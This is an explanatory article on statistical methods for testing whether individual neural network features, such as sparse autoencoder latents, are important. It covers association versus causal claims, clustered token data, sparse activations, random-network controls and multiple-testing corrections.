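# Statistical tests of the importance of individual neural network features

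## What it means to call a feature important

Interpretability research studies the internals of trained neural networks to explain what the networks do. Much of it involves searching for the internal units connected with a particular behaviour, such as a language model refusing a request or getting a name wrong. A typical study records thousands of units while the model processes a few hundred prompts, compares the prompts that produced the behaviour with those that did not, and reports a handful of units as important. Statistical tests help to separate the units that really differ from those that differ by chance.

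Reports that a feature is important commonly go wrong in two ways. First, testing thousands of units will produce hundreds that look convincing by chance alone. Second, "important" can mean at least four different things, each of which requires its own evidence.

### Neurons, latents and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads from that list and adds to it. In GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, the list has 768 numbers. All the numbers that a network computes between input and output are its activations. A neuron is a unit that applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Some neurons have an obvious interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey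 of the field, describes neurons in older text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is why Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count neurons among the poor units for dividing a network into parts. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Barez and colleagues warn that this is still a hypothesis, and that neurons with mixed responses can arise without such overlap.

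A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network that rewrites the model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few active units from a large dictionary. An encoder turns $x$ into a long list of values $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list. In the standard version, which Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, sets out, training minimises

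$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises total activation, which pushes the SAE to use few units at a time. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Latent $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$ and an activation $z_j$ on every token, and when it is active it adds $z_j d_j$ to the reconstructed activations.

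The standard SAEs for GPT-2 small, which Joseph Bloom released in 2024, have 24,576 latents at each layer they cover, 32 times the width of the residual stream. In practice, a latent is roughly a number that goes up on some texts and has a plausible but slightly wrong label. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked at one of these SAEs while the model completed short sentences about people handing things to each other. Latent 17,491, which has the machine-written label "cryptographic keys", fired when the object was "the keys" and was close to silent otherwise.

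A feature here is any neuron, or any direction in the activations, that a researcher studies as one unit. Barez and colleagues also require a feature's activation to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it. That is awkward for statistical purposes, because the definition then assumes the causal relevance that one wants to test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a purely geometric definition and leaves the meaning of a feature as an empirical question, which seems the better choice.

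### Ablation and steering

Researchers can also change a feature while the network runs. In ablation, they set the feature's activation to zero, or to a reference value such as its average, and measure how the output changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the model Gemma-2-9B. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting latent 99439 to zero at every position but the first raises this to 0.403, so the latent was slightly lowering the probability of the correct answer on this prompt.

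A feature's measured importance depends on the reference value that replaces its activation. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 on every prompt. Setting it to zero removes something the rest of the network always receives and may change the output a lot, while setting it to its average changes nothing. Both procedures are called ablation, so a report that doesn't specify which one it used is hard to interpret.

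Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, so that $h$ becomes $h+\alpha d_j$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In the best-known case, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 a direction in the residual stream along which one can move a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this success does not show that the model represents refusal only along that direction. Zero-ablation has no effect where a latent is already inactive, whereas steering can switch a feature on in contexts where it never occurs naturally, or push it to values it never takes.

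### What a test tells you

Suppose a latent has a mean activation of 1.4 on the prompts a model refuses and 1.1 on the prompts it answers. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to rule out, is that the latent behaves the same on both kinds of prompt and the gap of 0.3 is due to which prompts happened to be sampled. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis were true, so a p-value of 0.03 means that chance alone would produce such a gap in about 3 samples out of 100. It does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. That probability also depends on how many of the tested latents really do behave differently on the two kinds of prompt.

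A researcher who declares a difference whenever p falls below 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false positive in each test where the null hypothesis is true, meaning that no difference exists. The test can also miss a real difference, and its power is the probability that it detects one of a given size. If a latent's two means lie half a standard deviation apart, an ordinary t-test with 20 prompts in each group detects the difference about a third of the time. Reaching 80% power takes 64 prompts in each group. A nonsignificant result from 40 prompts in total is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists.

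Testing whether a feature is important requires an explicit null hypothesis. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability work often lacked one, and that researchers tended to assume, without checking, that a property of a single neuron mattered to what the network did. The field now uses more statistics, but the second problem persists.

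### Four claims under one word

A sentence like "this latent is important for refusal" can mean any of four things. In what follows, $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ on a prompt, and $y$ is the outcome (1 if the model refuses, 0 if it complies). $F(h)$ is some measured output of the model, such as the log-probability of an answer, as a function of its activations $h$.

The weakest claim is association: the feature's activation differs between conditions. The quantity to estimate is the difference in means,

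$$\delta_j=\mathbb{E}[z_j\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[z_j\mid y=0],$$

or a correlation if the outcome is a continuous score. The null hypothesis is $\delta_j=0$, though some tests work with the stronger null that the whole distribution of activations is the same in both conditions. The data are activations and outcomes on a sample of prompts, and nobody has to touch the network. Joshi and colleagues spell out what this evidence buys in the refusal case. It allows one to say that refusal is decodable from a layer. It does not allow one to say that the layer computes refusal, since some earlier part of the network may be feeding both the activations there and the refusal itself.

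A more demanding claim is that the feature carries information about the outcome that other features do not. Imagine two latents that both fire on the word "keys". If that word goes with failure, both latents show an association, but anyone who already knows the activation of one learns nothing from the other. The quantity of interest is the gain in predicting $y$ from adding feature $j$ to all the rest, and the null hypothesis is conditional independence,

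$$y\perp z_j\mid z_{-j},$$

where $z_{-j}$ stands for all the other features in the comparison. The data are still observational, but one now needs the activations of all the competing features on the same prompts, and enough prompts to learn how the features vary together. That is expensive. Enkhbayar, looking for latents that track the sentiment of film reviews, started with a dictionary of 32,768 and kept only the 512 most active, so as to have more sentences (4,096) than features.

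These two nulls are easy to confuse. Enkhbayar describes null features as those with no true association with the outcome, but the paper's method, which compares each feature with a synthetic copy called a knockoff, is designed to test the conditional null. When two latents are exact duplicates, the conditional null is true of both, so a perfect test would discard them even if the information they share matters a great deal. The result also depends on which other features are in the comparison, since removing one duplicate would make the other a discovery.

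Then there is the claim that changing the feature changes the output. The quantity is the average effect of a stated edit $\Delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(h+\Delta(h))-F(h)\right],$$

and the simplest null is that this average is zero. The data are pairs of runs on the same prompt, one with the edit and one without. Guo and colleagues have a toy case that shows how far this is from association. Two coordinates in a network always take the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, and changing it does nothing whatsoever. The reverse can happen too. A latent that fires equally on refused and answered prompts has no association with refusal, and removing it might still shift every output the model produces. More generally, they prove that without further assumptions about the network, observed activations and outcomes need not determine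 even the sign of an edit's effect.

Showing that a feature's effect differs from exactly zero is weak evidence of importance, because deleting almost any active latent changes the output slightly, and a test with enough prompts will detect the change. A useful test therefore needs a higher threshold, either an effect size fixed in advance or the effect of same-sized edits to randomly chosen features. Even a clear result applies only to the edit and prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that an intervention that changes refusal on the tested prompts does not establish that one has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive new ways of tricking the model.

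The strongest claim is that the behaviour needs the feature, or that the feature is enough to produce the behaviour. These are separate, and Barez and colleagues give a score for each. Let $M$ be the model's performance on the behaviour, for example its accuracy, averaged over prompts. Then

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M\text{ with the feature ablated}}{M\text{ intact}},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M\text{ with everything else ablated}}{M\text{ intact}}.$$

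If ablating the feature lowers accuracy from 80% to 20%, necessity is 0.75. If accuracy is 60% when only the feature is left running, sufficiency is also 0.75. But on a task where guessing gives 50%, a model that starts at 80% and loses the ability entirely yields a necessity of only 0.375, because accuracy stops falling at the level of guessing. A sensible null hypothesis is that the feature scores no higher than randomly chosen components of matched size. Testing it requires ablation runs on the behaviour in question, runs with everything outside the feature replaced, and the same runs for the random components. Barez and colleagues also ask for runs on unrelated behaviours, since a component whose removal damages everything the model does will score as necessary for refusal even if it has no specific role in refusal.

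Low scores are also ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that an ablation can leave behaviour unchanged because a redundant pathway takes over. A feature may therefore produce the behaviour in every normal run and still be dispensable. Several parts of a network may also each be sufficient for a behaviour, so showing that one suffices does not show that the model relies on it. Guo and colleagues rightly treat necessity and sufficiency as a broader question than the effect of an edit, since a feature can have a measurable effect without being necessary or sufficient.

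People confuse these claims because the everyday wording is the same for all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the resulting error estimand/claim mismatch, where the estimand is the exact quantity that a method sets out to measure. Machine-written labels on latents often cause this error. Joshi and colleagues note that such a label can predict well which texts activate a feature, which is an association, while readers take it as an account of what the feature does in the model.

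### Twenty-four thousand tests

Now take the weakest claim and apply it to every latent in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. Suppose that none of the 24,576 latents is associated with the outcome. Each test still has a 5% chance of returning p < 0.05, so the expected number of findings is

$$24{,}576\times 0.05\approx 1{,}229.$$

All of these findings are false. A threshold of p < 0.01 still lets through about 246, and p < 0.001 about 25. If the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would typically be around 0.00004, which would look like overwhelming evidence in a paper that reported only that latent. But latents overlap and fire together. The expected count of 1,229 stays the same, but the actual count varies more from one sample of prompts to the next, so a researcher could see a few hundred false findings or a few thousand. The figure also assumes that each test has exactly its stated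 error rate. Latents that never fire on the prompts cannot produce a finding, which lowers the count, and a test that suits the data badly can raise it.

Most of the reported findings would still be false if some latents had a true association. If 100 latents have one and the test has 80% power to detect each, the researcher gets about 80 true findings and about 1,224 false ones. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among reported findings, is then about 94%, even though each test has a false positive rate of only 5%.

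In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analyzed the scans with a method standard at the time, without correcting for the number of tests. The analysis identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of the sentence at p < 0.05. According to the paper, those correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. But a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction will not necessarily remove a result like this, because the activations still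 carry information about which words were in the sentence, so the association is real even though it doesn't reflect anything the network learned.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the subject, lists methods for screening thousands of neurons among the tools statisticians could still develop for this field.

### The order of work

Studies usually screen features by association and save interventions for a shortlist, largely because interventions take more compute. One pass over 300 prompts gives the activations of all 24,576 latents, and the association tests then take seconds. Ablating the latents one at a time on the same prompts could take up to 7.4 million more runs, or fewer if the study skips prompts on which a latent is inactive.

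Showing that a feature is important starts with testing each feature using a method that gives valid p-values for the data, then correcting for the number of features tested. The next step is to measure the size of the remaining differences, for instance with Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two means in standard deviations, because with enough prompts even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. The researcher then has to separate out features that merely duplicate each other, and only then change the few that remain to see whether the output changes. The last step is to repeat the analysis on new prompts, and preferably on other tasks and another dictionary, because features picked for looking strong in one sample tend to look weaker in the next.

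Screening by association first misses any feature that affects the output without being associated with the outcome, and later steps cannot recover it. Gradients can partly solve this. Guo and colleagues use a single backward pass per prompt to estimate what an intervention would do, which makes it feasible to screen features by estimated effect instead. The approximation gets worse as the edits get larger.

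## Getting a valid p-value for one feature

A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, and so on for every threshold. Statistical software will compute a p-value for any two columns of numbers, even if the result isn't valid. P-values computed from activations are often invalid, and correcting for the number of tests can't fix this.

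### Tokens are not independent

Suppose a researcher runs 200 prompts of 50 tokens each through a model, which refuses half of them, and records one latent's activation on every token. This gives 10,000 activations but only 200 outcomes, because the model refuses or answers each prompt as a whole. Tokens in the same prompt share a topic and a style, and the activation on each token depends on the tokens before it. If three of the refused prompts happen to be about chemistry, a chemistry latent will fire on dozens of their tokens. An ordinary t-test comparing the 5,000 activations from refused prompts with the 5,000 from answered ones treats each of those activations as separate evidence about refusal.

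The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the tokens of one prompt are. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they take many recordings from each animal, and Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, define the ICC as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, which here are prompts:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

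It is 0 if tokens in the same prompt are no more alike than tokens from different prompts, and 1 if the latent has the same activation on every token of a prompt.

Now take $m$ tokens from one prompt, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their sum contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, and each covariance equals $\text{ICC}\times\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the prompt's mean activation:

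$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}\right].$$

For independent tokens it would be just $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the design effect. With 50 tokens per prompt and an ICC of 0.3,

$$1+(50-1)\times 0.3=15.7,\qquad \frac{10{,}000}{15.7}\approx 637,$$

so the 10,000 tokens are worth about 637 independent observations. A test that ignores this uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{15.7}\approx 3.96$. A difference that seems to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual cutoff for p < 0.05, really lies only 0.49 standard errors away. Chance alone produces a difference that large about 62% of the time.

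The ICC of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the researcher has to estimate the value for each latent. A latent that fires on commas may have an ICC near zero, while one that follows the topic of a text will have a much higher one. Even an ICC of 0.02 would raise the false positive rate in this example to about 16%. Longer prompts hardly help, because with an ICC of 0.3 the 200 prompts can never be equivalent to more than 667 independent observations, however many tokens each contains. Splitting the same 10,000 tokens among 400 prompts of 25 would give the equivalent of about 1,220.

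The same arithmetic applies to prompts that share a template. If 200 prompts come from 10 templates, 20 from each, and the ICC between prompts of the same template is 0.2, the effective sample size is about 42. Sampling several responses from one prompt causes the same problem.

All of this assumes that each cluster falls entirely within one condition. Sometimes a cluster contains both conditions, as when a researcher compares names with other words in the same prompts. Each prompt then serves as its own control, so a prompt with generally high activations does not distort the comparison. But the difference between conditions may vary from prompt to prompt. When Aarts and colleagues simulated such data and ignored this variation, the false positive rate rose from 5% to between about 20% and 50%.

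The dependence between tokens can be very strong. A researcher recorded over 10,000 residual stream vectors at layer 10 of R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, one for each token as it answered 50 exam questions. The researcher then trained classifiers to identify which of the 50 responses a single vector came from. Guessing would be right 2% of the time, but a logistic regression was right more than 90% of the time. The researcher found that suspiciously high, but a random forest, another standard classifier, was still right 65% of the time. If every response has tokens in both the training data and the test data, a classifier trained on the same vectors to predict whether the model's final answer is correct can score well by identifying the response and using its label from the training data. These results are for whole activation vectors, so they don't measure the ICC of any single latent.

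Biologists have faced the same problem when measuring thousands of genes in thousands of cells from a few individuals. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* simulated cells from individuals who differed from one another, assigned each individual at random to a fake treatment or control group, and tested the cells. The tests falsely identified differences in hundreds of genes. A similar check on activations takes little compute. The researcher splits the answered prompts at random into two halves, tests every latent for a difference, and repeats with new splits. If far more than 5% of the latents have p < 0.05 on average across splits, the test is not valid for these data.

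### Averages, mixed models and grouped cross-validation

The simplest remedy is to reduce each prompt to one number, such as the latent's mean activation over the prompt's tokens, and compare the 100 numbers from one group with the 100 from the other. Aarts and colleagues advise against averaging because it discards information and may reduce statistical power. They prefer a mixed model, which fits all the observations at once and includes a separate term for how far each cluster lies from the overall average.

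McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, disagree, and I think they have the better of the argument. <br>

A mixed model and a t-test on the cluster averages are mathematically equivalent when every cluster has the same number of observations. In the paper's simulated example, with 12 clusters of 10 observations, both gave t = 2.68 and p = 0.023. The paper attributes the mixed model's supposed gain in power to a likelihood-ratio test that rejects too often when there are few clusters. Mixed models can also fail to fit properly, as they did in over 20% of the paper's small simulated samples when the ICC was 0.1. At that rate, a screen of 24,576 latents would leave about 5,000 fits to inspect.

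Single-cell biologists have also disagreed over whether to average or use mixed models. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* (Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld, 2021) found that averaging had less power than mixed models. In *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, Murphy and Skene (2022) corrected what they saw as flaws in that comparison, reran it, and found that averaging did better. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* compared 18 methods and also favoured averaging overall, though both approaches reduced false discoveries. For screening thousands of latents, averaging is the better default. If each prompt contains both conditions, the researcher can average each condition separately within each prompt and run a paired t-test. A mixed model for such data must let the effect vary between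 prompts; otherwise it will again produce too many false positives.

Combining a latent's token activations into one value per prompt requires choosing a summary. The mean depends on both how often the latent fires and how strongly. The maximum picks up a single strong firing, but it tends to be higher in longer prompts. If refused prompts are longer than answered ones, many latents will therefore seem to be associated with refusal. Trying several summaries and reporting the best one invalidates the p-value, so researchers have to choose the summary before running the test.

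For classifiers, the equivalent remedy is grouped cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation splits the data into parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the rest. The grouped version keeps all tokens from one prompt, or all prompts from one template, in the same part, so recognising a prompt no longer helps.

### Activations that are mostly zero

Averaging leaves one number per prompt, and for a typical SAE latent most of those numbers are zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, of which 80 to 320 were active on a given token. The average latent therefore fires on 0.1% to 0.4% of tokens, and many fire far less often. For synthetic data meant to imitate real activations, the same researchers drew firing rates ranging from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. If a latent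 has a 0.1% chance of firing on each token, independently of the other tokens, it will fire in about 5% of 50-token prompts, or 10 prompts out of 200.

Three tests are in common use for comparing two groups. Welch's t-test divides the difference in means by its standard error without assuming that the two groups have equal variances:

$$t=\frac{\bar z_1-\bar z_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_0^2/n_0}}.$$

It relies on the sample means being roughly normally distributed. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test replaces the activations with their ranks, so extreme values lose their influence. A permutation test shuffles the labels "refused" and "answered" among the prompts $B$ times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

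$$p=\frac{1+\text{count}}{B+1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps the false positive rate at or below its stated level for any number of shuffles.

The tests can give very different p-values on the same data. The table shows p-values for three invented latents on 100 refused and 100 answered prompts. The rank test uses the usual normal approximation, and the permutation test counts every possible split of the prompts.

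| Latent | Difference in means | Welch | Rank-sum | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 5 refused prompts and no answered ones, always at 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.059 |
| The same, but one of the five activations is 50 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.024 | 0.059 |
| Fires on 10 prompts in each group, at 3 when refused and 1 when answered | 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.81 | 0.047 |

If the labels are unrelated to the first latent's activations, the five firing prompts fall into the two groups almost like five coin tosses. All five land in the same group about 5.9% of the time, so the exact p-value is about 0.059. Welch's test and the approximate rank test both give less than half that, because five nonzero values are too few for the normal approximation. The second latent's difference in means is more than ten times as large, but its single strong activation also inflates the standard error, so Welch's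 p-value rises to 0.28.

The rank test misses the difference in the third latent, which fires three times as strongly on refused prompts, with no overlap between the two groups' nonzero activations. Because 180 of the 200 prompts are tied at zero, the test responds almost entirely to how often a latent fires, so it can support a claim about firing rates but not one about strength. Ranking also doesn't correct for clustering. *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* lists the rank-sum test, along with the t-test, among the methods that inflate false positives when researchers treat every cell as independent.

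Permutation tests are the safest of the three here, but the shuffling has to follow the structure of the data. Shuffling labels among individual tokens brings back the 62% error rate, so the labels of all tokens in a prompt must move together. If each template contains both refused and answered prompts, labels should move only between prompts from the same template.

A permutation test also tests the stronger null hypothesis that the whole distribution of activations is the same in both conditions. Suppose there are 20 refused prompts and 180 answered ones, and a latent has the same mean in both groups but twice the standard deviation among the refused. A permutation test of the difference in means will reject about a quarter of the time. Recomputing Welch's t after each shuffle, instead of the difference in means, largely solves this in reasonably large samples and is a good default.

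The smallest p-value a permutation test can give depends on the design as well as on the number of shuffles. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAE training methods using 13 runs per method. Because their claims were about training methods, they treated each run as one data point, regardless of how many tokens they used to evaluate it. They pooled the 26 values from two methods, split them at random into two groups of 13, and repeated the split 4 million times. The smallest p-value this could give was about $2.5\times10^{-7}$, and counting every possible split would lower it only to $1.9\times10^{-7}$. The smallest possible p-value also depends on how often a latent fires. In the balanced design above, a latent must fire on at least six prompts before the test can give p < 0.05, and a threshold corrected for thousands of tests requires many more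 firings and shuffles. Before testing, researchers can drop latents that fire too rarely, as long as they count firings without looking at the labels.

### Choosing what to compare the feature with

Shuffling the labels tests whether the latent's activation is related to refusal at all. The two could be related only because refused prompts are longer or contain more violent words, in which case a latent that responds to violent words would pass the test easily. To rule this out, the researcher can pair each refused prompt with an answered one of the same length and nearly the same wording, such as a question about killing a neighbour and one about killing a weed, and swap labels only within pairs. A latent that passes this test is responding to something that differs between the paired prompts, although that may still be something other than refusal.

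A control has to resemble the real data in the ways that affect the result, such as sparsity. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) tested how well vectors from BERT predict lists of properties belonging to concepts. One control filled the table of concepts and properties with random numbers. Another gave each concept as many properties as it originally had but chose them at random, so the table stayed mostly empty. The vectors predicted the second control significantly better than the first. Anyone who used only the first could mistake an effect of the table's sparsity for knowledge in BERT.

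To test whether training put the information there, the researcher runs the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, each against 100 randomised networks. In the first, linear classifiers predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's activations. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

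The third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model predicted the coordinates clearly better than the randomised copies, so training the layers had helped in this case.

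Comparing a layer with a random network measures how much the trained layers add. A layer that fails to beat the random network may still contain the information, since random layers also pass along which words were in the text.

This null is harder to apply to one latent than to a layer, because latent 17,491 has no counterpart in a random network. One workable version compares the strongest association in the trained network's dictionary with the strongest in each random network's dictionary. Reaching a p-value of 0.05, the weakest conventional threshold, requires at least 19 random networks, each with its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end processor to train one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so training the 19 SAEs for a single test would take about 228 hours.

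SAEs trained on random networks produce convincing latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained weights, three kinds of random weights, and a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models, while the noise control scored near chance.

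The latents themselves differed, though. In the random networks they tended to respond to one token or a few, while in the trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. One latent from a random network fired on the word "trainers" whether it meant tennis coaches or running shoes. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies, on one-layer language models and on models of chess, that did find differences between trained and random networks. Their result therefore counts against using description scores as proof that a latent reflects something learned, but it doesn't show how many latents do.

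Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One of their tests closely resembles an association screen. For each concept, they chose the latent with the largest difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. With 225 latents active per token, an ordinary SAE and one whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values both reached an accuracy of 0.70. An SAE with a random, fixed encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They conclude that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

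"Chance" has an unusual meaning there, because the texts really do differ along those random directions. Shuffling the labels would therefore not expose such a latent as a false positive. The random SAEs also did not match ordinary SAEs on every measure. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for description accuracy, while the average for an ordinary SAE was 0.90. The closest variant scored 0.88, but its training could turn each decoder direction up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

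For a behaviour such as refusal, a random network also has the limitation that it never refuses anything. The researcher can instead test whether the random network's latents are associated with the trained model's refusals on the same prompts. If the association is as strong as it is for the trained model's latents, the wording of the prompts is enough to explain it, and the association is not evidence that training gave the model a feature connected with refusal.

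## Correcting for thousands of tests

A correction for multiple testing takes a list of p-values and sets a stricter cutoff for calling a result a finding. It cannot make invalid p-values valid. In the earlier example, treating 10,000 tokens from 200 prompts as independent made the standard errors too small by a factor of 3.96. Suppose a researcher makes this mistake for all 24,576 latents, each with the same ICC of 0.3, and none is associated with refusal. With this many tests, the Bonferroni correction, one of the strictest in common use, requires a difference of at least 4.75 standard errors. Because the standard errors are too small, about 23% of latents appear to meet that cutoff by chance, which produces roughly 5,700 false findings. When the p-values are valid, the right correction depends on which errors the researcher wants to limit.

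### Two error rates

A family of tests is the set of hypotheses over which a researcher controls an error rate. Suppose a family contains $m$ tests and the researcher reports $R$ findings, of which $V$ are false. The researcher knows $R$ but never learns $V$. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, compare two ways of limiting $V$. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false finding,

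$$\text{FWER}=P(V\ge 1),$$

and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings,

$$\text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{R}\right],$$

where $V/R$ counts as 0 if there are no findings. A list of 200 findings with 5 false ones is a failure by the standard of the FWER. By the standard of the FDR it is a list with a 2.5% share of errors.

If every null hypothesis in the family is true, every finding is false, so $V/R$ is 1 whenever the researcher reports a finding, and the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise, the FDR is at most the FWER, so a procedure that controls the FWER at 5% also controls the FDR at 5%. A procedure that controls only the FDR can use looser cutoffs and detect more of the real associations.

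### Five procedures on ten p-values

Suppose ten latents have the p-values 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.015, 0.024, 0.041, 0.060, 0.19, 0.45 and 0.80. Without correction, six fall below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, $m$, and uses the result as the cutoff for every p-value. Here the cutoff is $0.05/10=0.005$, and two latents pass. This controls the FWER because each true null has a probability of at most $0.05/m$ of passing, and the probability that at least one passes can't exceed the sum of those probabilities, which is at most 0.05. This bound holds however the tests depend on one another.

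Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, then $0.05/(m-2)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. On the list, 0.001 and 0.004 pass but 0.009 exceeds its cutoff of 0.00625, so Holm also gives two findings. The looser cutoffs still control the FWER under any dependence among the tests. Suppose that $m_0$ of the nulls are true, and consider the smallest p-value among them. At most $m-m_0$ p-values can come before it, so its cutoff is at most $0.05/m_0$. The probability that any of the $m_0$ true nulls has a p-value that small is at most 0.05. Since Holm also never gives fewer findings than Bonferroni, there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni, though its single cutoff is handy for rough calculations.

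The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR at a chosen level $q$. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

BH counts the $k$ smallest p-values as findings. On the list, the fifth p-value is 0.024, below its cutoff of 0.025, and every later p-value is above its own cutoff, so BH gives five findings. A p-value can miss the cutoff for its own rank and still be a finding if a later one passes. If there are only two tests and both give p = 0.04, Holm gives no findings and BH gives two.

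Benjamini and Hochberg also describe the rule as accepting as many p-values as possible while the estimated share of false findings stays at or below $q$. If a researcher accepts every p-value up to $t$, chance should produce at most about $mt$ false findings. Dividing $mt$ by the number of p-values accepted gives a rough upper estimate of the false share. Accepting everything up to 0.024 gives $10\times0.024/5=4.8\%$. Going up to 0.041 gives $10\times0.041/6=6.8\%$, which is over the limit.

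The original proof requires the p-values of the true nulls to be independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet this condition if no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic in the family. A typical screen of SAE latents doesn't fit that case because the tests are two-sided and some latents tend to be inactive when others are active.

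For arbitrary dependence, they proved that BH still controls the FDR if one replaces $q$ with

$$\frac{q}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m}.$$

With ten tests the divisor is 2.93, and this Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure gives only one finding. Bonferroni gives more, even though controlling the FWER is the more demanding goal. The divisor also lowers the cutoffs for the smallest p-values, so the cutoffs are looser than Bonferroni's only from rank three on.

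The penalty protects against a worst case that few data sets resemble. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that reaches the bound "quite bizarre", and cite work on two negatively correlated normal statistics in which the error rate exceeded the nominal level only slightly. Ordinary BH is therefore a reasonable default for screening latents, as long as the researcher states that the proof of FDR control doesn't strictly cover the data. Another version, e-BH, uses e-values instead of p-values and controls the FDR under any dependence.

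Storey's method loosens BH by estimating the share of true nulls, $\pi_0$. P-values from true nulls spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real associations mostly give small ones, so the p-values above some point $\lambda$ come mainly from true nulls. *Bon-EV*, a paper on a related procedure, gives the estimate as

$$\hat\pi_0=\frac{\#\{p_i>\lambda\}}{(1-\lambda)\,m}$$

and the cutoff for rank $i$ as $iq/(m\hat\pi_0)$. If 80% of the nulls are true, the cutoffs are 25% looser than those of BH. On the list of ten, with $\lambda=0.5$, only one p-value lies above $\lambda$, so $\hat\pi_0=0.2$ and the method gives eight findings, one of them with a p-value of 0.19. An estimate that rests on a single p-value is worthless.

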